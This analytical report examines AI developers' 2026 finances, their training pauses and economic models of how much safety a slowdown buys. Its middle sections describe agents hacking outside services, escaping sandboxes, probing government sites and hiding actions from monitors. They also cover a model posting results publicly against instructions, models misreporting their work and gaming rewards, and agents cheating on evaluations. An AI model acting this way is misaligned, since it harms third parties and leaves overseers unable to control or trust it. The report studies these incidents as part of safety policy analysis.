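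By September, OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing. It tried to raise at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The lower valuation adds little to the cost of raising $20 billion, since OpenAI would have to give investors about 1.6% of the company instead of 1.4%. The smaller round matters more because it would leave OpenAI with $10 billion less to spend on compute.

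The cut came as OpenAI's sales stalled, which the Wall Street Journal attributed largely to the sluggish debut of its GPT-6.2 model. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it doesn't need the new money urgently. This suggests that investors will pay less for a developer whose latest model disappoints customers. They might react similarly to a developer that deliberately released no new model while its competitors did.

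Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value varied much more. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in its May fundraising, according to *Have delayed mega-IPOs intensified pressure on AI funding?* (Ficenec, 2026). In October, some investors cut their valuations from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after Anthropic disclosed slower growth. It later offered its shares at $70 to $78 each, and strong demand let it price them at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

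Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion. Most of the 980 million shares were new, and the company's founders sold the rest. The banks managing the sale could buy up to 147 million more. If they bought all of them, the total would rise to $93.5 billion, more than the $85.7 billion SpaceX raised in its June listing (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which briefly valued the company at about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, which valued it at about $1.75 trillion. The closing price was 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

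Anthropic received about $105 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Existing shareholders gave up about 7% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, compared with a little over 5% if the valuation had been $2 trillion. The fall in its expected valuation was therefore expensive for shareholders, but Anthropic still raised as much money as it wanted.

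Some investors bought Anthropic's shares because they were moving away from the companies that build AI infrastructure. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors said that the market might be moving from investment "in compute at any cost" towards what the compute produces. Altimeter, Brad Gerstner's firm and an early investor in Anthropic, had also reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure. This shift could help developers in a slowdown if investors believe that developers can keep selling their existing models.

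Investors also bought the shares knowing that Amodei wanted slower progress. On the day of the listing, he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its models safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported. The promise did not frighten investors away. But so far Anthropic has only accepted fairly short delays, so investors may have assumed that it would never make a very costly one, or that its competitors would slow down too. Ynet had asked in September whether the managers of a listed company could afford to hold back a product worth billions, and Anthropic has not yet had to make that decision as a listed company.

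Anthropic could use the money from the listing to avoid borrowing at high rates. If lenders wanted 10% to finance a $40 billion site, Anthropic could pay for the site itself and save $4 billion a year in interest. It would give up the roughly $2 billion a year it could earn by lending that money to the US government at 4.92%, so it would be about $2 billion a year better off. But it would have $40 billion less cash to keep it going if a slowdown hurt its sales.

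## What did the pauses of 2026 cost, and what was done with the time?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in 2026, mostly for a few weeks at a time. They used most of that time to repair the systems in which they train and test models. These pauses are the only direct evidence of what a slowdown costs. However, neither company has said how much money it lost, and the pauses were too short and partial to have a clearly visible effect on revenue.

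| Pause | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Other research and training; all customer products |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | Until 28 August | One very large reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Sales and new releases |
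| Anthropic, April | About a month | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | Testing and repair of those environments |
| Anthropic, August | Several weeks | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Model development more broadly |
| Anthropic, disclosed in October | More than a month | Pretraining of its next model | Sales and, presumably, other research |

### OpenAI's summer pause

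OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack in which its agents hacked Hugging Face and, as Forlini (2026) reported, four other services that the company did not name. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, the company also halted reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release. OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

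OpenAI gained a second reason for caution on 7 August, when it concluded that its unreleased Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

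During the pause, engineers strengthened the isolation of any program that runs code written by a model and closed off more of the research network from the internet. They also extended automatic monitoring, which had concentrated on the work OpenAI considered riskiest. It now covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

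The new rules also delayed safety research, because it runs on the same clusters. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first, but a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports encouraging test results. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. But OpenAI credited Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which began as early as pretraining, so two weeks of extra work can explain only part of it.

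OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run. That run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it probably delayed those versions rather than Astra itself. Any delay to Astra is hard to measure because OpenAI had not announced a release date, but even if the model had been ready on 7 August, it came out less than four weeks late.

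On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused its own staff's access to another model, which could work on a task for a long time. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but this one often looked for a way around them. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but it published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI used the pause to build new tests and do more alignment work.

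### Eleven days in September

OpenAI announced a wider pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). In one case, agents found keys for developers at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information.

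OpenAI later attributed the pause to a research model that had exploited a configuration error that month and gained limited access to the internet, although the timing had suggested that the incidents described above were the cause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began around 20 September, five days before the public heard of it.

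OpenAI spent part of the time having teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it. The exercise also helped other companies, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

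Outsiders have less evidence that the repairs worked. On 22 October, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the safety research group Redwood Research described several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

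According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after the summer pause that pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period. OpenAI's September pause roughly fits that description, because the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also said it expected to pause again as AI develops. But OpenAI itself decides when its safeguards are sufficient, and every extra day delays its next model.

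### Anthropic's repairs began before the summer

Anthropic lost three days of training to its first correction. In February, the company noticed that its Mythos Preview model, then in training, had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where no one had mentioned a reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version from before these habits appeared, changed the training environments and continued from there, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

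By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide what it is really thinking. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system that manages them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and allowed each flagged environment to return only after they had fixed it.

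Anthropic later tested how much damage such flaws can do. Its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then gave it simulated versions of the summer's security incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own rewards. No publicly available Claude model given the same tests behaved as badly. This suggests the April clean-up was worthwhile. However, the experiment probably exaggerates the danger of ordinary mistakes, because all 80 environments were exploitable. The clean-up was incomplete because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

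Anthropic began a separate security effort in early April because it had decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-equipped thieves and that its defences had not kept up with its own use of AI agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these moves alongside the company's response to the summer's incidents, but the moves came months earlier. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had by early summer.

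Incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July led to another pause. Claude models had broken into three real organisations' systems during tests by an outside company, whose test environment was accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. During those weeks, it built software that detects and blocks attempts to escape. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better software.

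The Indian Express reported that the delay to Anthropic's next model was a precaution against theft. Better security should make the finished model harder for a rival or a government to steal, but it does not improve the model's behavior.

### Finished models that stayed off the market

Both companies also withheld models they had already paid to train. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so they could look for weaknesses in their products before attackers did (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026)). The restriction may also have helped Anthropic commercially. One specialist told Fortune (2026) that the approach "plays really well" with security chiefs at large companies, who are potential customers.

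In August, Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, though it was not slowing development broadly (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

OpenAI gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying on 28 September that the model had not met its standards. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

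GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI presumably trained it at least partly under the summer's stricter rules, so better monitoring and isolation had not been enough to produce a better-behaved model.

Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI much less than it would have if the company had had nothing else new to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and that OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. This means OpenAI launched two models during its September training pause.

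The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was involuntary. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including some of its own employees, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

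The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to bring Fable into line with US interests. The suspension affected sales, not research, so it provides little evidence about the cost of a research slowdown.

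### Revenue before and after

The next table sets the pauses beside new models and sales. OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts, so its rows give a run rate.

| Company and period | Pauses and withheld models | New models | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to March | Three days of training discarded | | About $4.7 billion |
| Anthropic, April to June | Environments frozen; engineers moved; Fable 5 suspended | Mythos, for selected companies | About $11.5 billion |
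| Anthropic, July to September | Higher-risk training paused; a stronger model withheld | Opus 5.5 | About $17 billion |
| OpenAI, August and September | Two training pauses | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | Run rate of about $50 billion in September |
| OpenAI, October and November | GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | GPT-6.2 | Run rate of about $50 billion in November |

Anthropic grew fastest in the quarter when it diverted the most engineers and lost its best public model for 18 days, but demand for Claude was growing so fast that it would have hidden a fairly large loss from the disruption. Customers could also still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8. Growth then slowed in the quarter with the August pause, but Mowshowitz mainly blames the models, and Anthropic had presumably finished training most of the models it sold that quarter before the pause began.

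OpenAI's sales stalled after its pauses, when GPT-6.2 disappointed customers. The pauses may have contributed to that disappointment by leaving less time for training. A pause in research should reduce sales only later, when the next model arrives late or is weaker than planned. By then the company has made many other decisions that also affect the model, and outsiders can't separate their effects from those of the pause.

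The chips that stopped training might even have earned money by serving customers. If the paused runs used as much compute as Astra's training, Meritz's estimate of $17 million a day implies that the chips could have brought in about $240 million over two weeks. This is probably too high, for the same reasons as the original estimate. OpenAI has not said whether it used the chips this way or left them idle.

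### The costs that are known

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give an amount. The only published dollar figure is for a separate cost, the compute OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Outside experts put it at $4 million to $15 million, according to Forlini, which is less than three hours of revenue at OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion a year.

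Transferring the engineers probably cost Anthropic little too, at least in salaries. If each of the 150 engineers cost $1 million a year, three months of their time would cost less than $40 million. Anthropic's operating costs other than compute were about $8 billion in the first half of the year. The features its product teams did not build may have been worth much more, but Anthropic has published no estimate.

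Neither company has disclosed how much revenue it lost, how many chips stood idle, how much staff time the repairs took or how much later its future models will arrive. The delay to future models could hurt the companies most, because customers readily switch to the best model available.

OpenAI has disclosed one continuing cost, which may eventually exceed that of the pauses. Its new monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the share varies greatly between kinds of work. At that rate, ten weeks of monitoring uses as much compute as running the monitored models for two weeks. The August pause ended after two weeks, but OpenAI has to pay for monitoring as long as it trains and tests models this way.

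## How much safety would extra time buy?

A year of extra time could remove most of the danger from stronger AI models or very little of it. The result depends mainly on safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the danger. Nobody has measured this. AI agents can now do some safety research quickly and cheaply, but the best evidence comes from problems where progress is easy to measure.

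### Why time might be worth more now

Delaying a dangerous model makes it safer only if the developer learns something useful in the meantime. The extra time also has to come before the dangerous capabilities do. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay adds only two or three days of such time.

The argument for slowing down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* assumes that, in some realistic scenarios, AI will kill or disempower all of humanity unless alignment researchers get much more time. Researchers might instead solve the problem in time without a slowdown, or fail to solve it even with one, and in either case the delay would add little safety.

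Amodei argues that slowing down makes sense now but didn't in 2023, because researchers can learn much more from current models. He compared aligning the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and called today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Anthropic's test with 80 flawed training environments is one example of what he means.

Current models can also carry out some safety research themselves, which could make each month of a slowdown more productive.

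### What automated researchers can fix

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested this idea. The researchers gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and helping with disguised harmful requests.

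Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model on one chip for about 30 minutes. Separate software then scored the trained model on three to five public tests. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The software also disqualified any method that clearly weakened the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

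The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The best methods worked on an extra test the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also did well in most of the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used to provoke the failures.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

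Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The human researchers had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of their advantage was luck. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own, which is a fairer sign of their ability.

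Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so the result doesn't mean that it had replaced nearly all of Anthropic's alignment work.

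The experiment supports Amodei's claim that current models make some safety research much faster. It is weaker evidence for a slowdown, because a developer does not need an extra year to fix a failure that agents can fix in two days. The extra year would matter most for failures that take much longer to find, test or repair, and Chen and colleagues did not study those.

Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, so researchers would need many long runs to test each possible fix. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to measure. Fixing even the failures they studied required several good tests, because when the agents optimised for only one, the improvement did not carry over to other situations. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning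 on other tasks.

Automated research could also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear measure of success, where both people and AI agents may miss systematic errors. A developer could then wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. Extra time would help only if some of it went into finding those errors.

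Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. These agents made little effort to avoid detection, and one that tried harder could manipulate the tests themselves.

Anthropic researchers wrote on the company's alignment blog that solving the problem definitively "could easily take many years". If they are right, the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would not be enough to solve it, though it could still lower the risk.

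### How a delay could lower the risk

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) to work out what a delay would achieve at different levels of safety productivity. The study is an unreviewed working paper, and its main inputs are judgments rather than measurements.

The analysis covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months, and the developer uses 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

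Capabilities improve slowly at first and then very fast. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so the eightfold growth in compute over the 18 months makes research about 2.8 times as fast. Better AI models speed it up by another factor of ten by the end. Research is then about 28 times as fast as at the start, and the second half of the progress takes only about three months.

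Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that protects every later model. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual 5% share of compute removes 8.3% of all later danger, so halving the danger takes about eight months. If the company put all its compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, it would learn only about 2.7 times as fast, and each halving would take 2.9 months. The gain is limited partly by diminishing returns to compute and partly because some learning, such as studying models already in use, needs no dedicated compute.

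The danger comes from running a model that might act against its developers' intentions and from moving to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet. Running a model adds risk every month, while the risk of moving to a stronger one depends on how much capability increases, however long that takes. A slowdown therefore exposes people to each model for longer, and it reduces the risk of moving to the next one only if researchers learn something useful in the meantime.

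In Gan's notation, the monthly hazard is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger of operating the current model, *k* is the danger of each unit of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

Gan adds up the monthly hazards over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because a later month adds risk only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

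The difference is much larger when the danger is high. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. Halving that to 0.69 reduces the probability only to 50%. Safety research would have to cut *H* by a factor of about 17 to bring the probability down to 8%.

### Whether the research can finish in time

Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the total hazard from three frontier companies below about 4.9% a month, or 1.6% each. The regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival country catch up. Development can therefore take at most 30 months.

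The monthly limit alone would not make the period very safe. If the hazard stayed at 4.9% for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%. A good plan has to keep the hazard well below the limit for most of that time.

Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the limit. Researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the limit. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures).

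That fits within the 30 months, but it would take more than 34 months if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes. Below 57% of the assumed productivity, no plan could keep both promises. The real threshold is higher, because the 57% figure assumes that the company uses all its compute for safety research, which would leave none to develop the final model.

Gan therefore proposes a two-stage plan. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and does not improve its models. It then follows its original development schedule, a year late, and uses all the compute it can spare for safety research. The developer can keep both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The requirement is higher than 57% mainly because advancing at full pace to the final model is as dangerous as operating it, so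 researchers have to halve the danger once more.

At that minimum productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Interpolating between Gan's other results suggests that a company racing at full speed would face a risk of about 88% at the same productivity. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the risk is 2% under the plan and 75% at full speed.

Under the plan, customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months, and over five years they would lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received. The five-year loss is small only because compute keeps growing, so most of the value comes in the later years. Few companies could follow this plan without outside help. If Anthropic had no revenue from now on and still had to make its contracted compute payments, its cash would last only about two years.

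A cheaper plan with a much shorter interruption would also leave the risk at about 8%, if the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes. Customers would go without service for 7.5 months, then get 39% of the compute until development finished. They would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but would still lose about half of what they would have received in the first two years. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore be worth a lot of money to developers, because it could allow this shorter interruption.

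### Why the wait depends on new chips

The second stage of Gan's plan works because compute keeps growing during the first. To repeat its original schedule, the developer needs the research compute it would have used a year earlier, which was 50% of its total then. If its total compute has since quadrupled, that amount is now 12.5%, leaving 87.5% for safety research.

Capability research would need 25% if compute only doubled during the wait, and the full 50% if compute did not grow at all. The last column of this table uses Gan's formula for how fast researchers learn and assumes that compute grows at its normal rate after the wait.

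| Compute after a year's wait | Share needed for capability research | Share left for safety research | Danger of the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as much | 12.5% | 87.5% | 1 |
| Twice as much | 25% | 75% | 1.3 times as high |
| No more than before | 50% | 50% | 2.2 times as high |

The danger rises less than you might expect from the shares, because extra compute for safety research has diminishing returns. But with no growth in compute, the plan would fulfill both promises only if safety research were at least 78% as productive as assumed, up from 69%.

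The safety gained from a pause therefore depends partly on whether the developer can keep paying for new compute while it waits. Anthropic's contracted compute payments for the year to September 2027 are about 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter bill. Newer chips do more work per dollar, but the growth in Anthropic's compute still looks closer to a doubling than to Gan's fourfold growth. Anthropic could order more, though a company with no revenue would struggle to pay for it. If a general slowdown made lenders more cautious or led developers to cancel orders, less compute would be available for safety research afterwards.

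### How much depends on guesses

Gan took several inputs from the AI Futures Project's pacing proposals. The project supposed that full-speed development would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that limits on risk could reduce that chance to about 40%. It gave these numbers only "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment.

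Gan takes his figure for safety productivity from the same example. He assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant and 5% of it used for safety research, causes the fall from 75% to 40%. *H* then has to fall from 1.39 to 0.51. The wait itself adds about 0.02, so a year of research has to remove about 64% of the later danger, or 8.3% a month, compounded.

Gan assumed that a year of safety research is valuable, so his results can't serve as independent evidence that it is. They are more useful for seeing what happens if the assumption is wrong. The next table shows the risk after a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its capability research compute to safety research. Gan adjusted the underlying danger so that the risk at full speed is 75% in every row.

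| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe after the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| A quarter of Gan's assumption | 54% |
| Half | 40% |
| As assumed | 20% |
| One and a half times | 10% |

Nobody can say with confidence which row is closest to the truth. Chen and colleagues measured how well agents reduce particular failures in tests, but no one knows how much fixing those failures would lower the chance of a catastrophe.

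The benefit of extra time also depends on how long safety knowledge stays useful. Gan's main results assume that everything researchers learn from early models still works on much stronger ones. If half the value of that knowledge disappeared by the end, his two-stage plan would need safety research to be 7% more productive than he assumes. Some loss seems likely, given GPT-6.1 Astra's weaker results in two safety evaluations.

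Many people also think the initial risk is far below 75%. Gan cites Samotsvety Forecasting's 25% estimate for an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. A lower initial risk does not change the productivity his plan needs, as long as the regulator lowers the monthly limit in proportion, but it does reduce the benefit. By the same formula, a pause that cuts a 75% risk to 40% would cut a 10% risk to about 4%, a reduction of 6 percentage points instead of 35.

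### Living longer with existing models

A pause keeps the current model in use for longer. Early in Gan's scenario, that model is still fairly weak, so operating it for an extra 12 months would add a risk of less than 3%, even if researchers learned nothing in that time. A year of productive research would prevent far more risk later.

In Gan's analysis, waiting does more harm than good by about the sixteenth month, because the current model is already very dangerous and few stronger models remain that could benefit from new safety knowledge. A company in this position would probably have to withdraw the model from use as well as stop development. The analysis does not include that option, so it may overstate the danger of a late pause.

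A steady slowdown can be worse than an early pause if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute throughout, which delays the end by a year. If safety research were useless, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would spend longer operating every model, including the most dangerous ones. Requiring researchers to use older models would raise the chance by almost 17 points, because that rule causes most of its delay near the end. At the safety research productivity Gan assumes, both rules lower the risk.

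### Pausing early or late

Safety research may become more productive as models improve, which is a reason to save a pause for later. In 2022, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* listed a version of this argument: if safety work is best done just before someone builds a dangerous model, perhaps developers should get as close to that point as they can and then stop.

The AI Futures Project also considers extra time more valuable near the end, when moving too fast is more dangerous and smarter models can help with alignment and governing AI. It therefore criticises fixed limits on research compute because they provide most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. But it notes that spending time at lower capability levels leaves competitors less to steal or copy if a developer's security is poor.

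Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause, after which development resumes on its original schedule. If safety productivity stays constant, the developer should pause immediately, which lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Pausing immediately is still best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end, because later research protects fewer models. Waiting helps noticeably only if productivity triples and half of the early knowledge also loses its value. In that case it is best to start the pause in month nine, but the risk is still 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

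In these examples, a developer loses at most about three percentage points by pausing too early, but could lose much more by pausing too late. Half of the progress comes in the last three months, so a company waiting for the ideal moment could easily miss it, especially if it didn't know how fast its models were about to improve.

This is a fairly good argument for pausing early, but it depends on the assumption that productivity only triples. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that safety research has become far more than three times as productive since 2023. If productivity rose that much again, waiting would be worth more than Gan's figures suggest. His analysis also begins only when AI can fully automate software engineering, so it does not show whether a developer should pause before then.

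### Catching up after a pause

A developer that keeps receiving chips during a pause can move faster when it ends. In Gan's scenario, a company that stopped capability research for the first 12 months and then went back to using half its compute for it would reach the final level only about five months late.

Gan finds that this catch-up can even reduce the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, the 12-month pause would still lower the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because the company would spend less time operating its later, more dangerous models. This is why the table above shows a small benefit even with no safety productivity.

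That benefit should probably count for little. It depends on the assumption that a given increase in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. But faster progress would leave developers less time to test each model and notice problems before they trained the next one. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to the speed of progress. He also cites the AI Futures Project's warning that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause very fast progress once the agreement ended.

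His two-stage plan avoids the problem by limiting capability research to 12.5% of compute after the pause. The developer would have to keep to that limit for 18 months, even though it would own enough chips to go much faster and its rivals might be going faster.

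## Should the computing power for safety come from customers or from capability research?

A developer that wants more chips for safety research, and can't get new ones soon, has to take them from its customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers reduces sales now but doesn't delay new models. Taking them from capability research delays better models, which gives safety researchers more time but also keeps people exposed to the current models for longer. In the one economic model that compares the two directly, taking chips from customers is cheaper under the standard assumptions. For a company with Anthropic's finances, taking them from capability research would probably be cheaper.

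### Two ways to free the same chips

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures both options by the services customers lose. The scenario covers the same 18-month development period as Gan's work on pauses. At full speed, capability research gets 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

A regulator then looks for the division of compute with the lowest risk, within two limits. The first is a cap on the services customers lose, which Gan mostly sets at 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The second is again a 12-month limit on delays, which hardly matters here because none of Gan's main plans causes a delay of more than five and a half months.

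Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of the compute used to provide them, which means customers need four times the compute to get twice the value. So they can give up 22% of their compute and lose only 11.5% of the value. If capability research keeps its 50% of compute, the cap allows customers' share to fall from 45% to 35.2% and safety's share to rise from 5% to 14.8%.

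Research speed follows the same rule, so a developer that halved its capability research would finish about four months late, and each percentage point it moved out of research at the margin would delay it by about three days. Because of this delay, a chip taken from capability research lowers the hazard by 25% more than one taken from customers, since the extra time for learning helps over five times as much as the longer exposure hurts. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, the longer exposure would outweigh the learning.

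### Why it matters who gets the chips afterwards

Slowing capability research makes customers wait longer both for better models and for the chips that the research will free up when development is finished.

If all those chips can serve customers, customers' share jumps from 35% to 95% at the end and their services become 64% more valuable, so every day of delay is expensive. If the chips are unsuitable for customers, their share returns only to 45%, services improve by 13%, and a delay costs much less. The two sources cost the same when finishing would improve services by 34%, which happens at a final customer share of about 63.5%. Above that share, it is cheaper to take chips from customers, and below it, from capability research.

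The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety research, starting from the plan in which safety research has 14.8%. Services lost are given as a share of what customers would receive over the 18 months at full speed. The last column is the fall in cumulative hazard divided by the services lost.

| Source of the extra point | Services lost | Fall in cumulative hazard | Fall per 1% of services |
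|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.3% | 0.033 | 0.026 |
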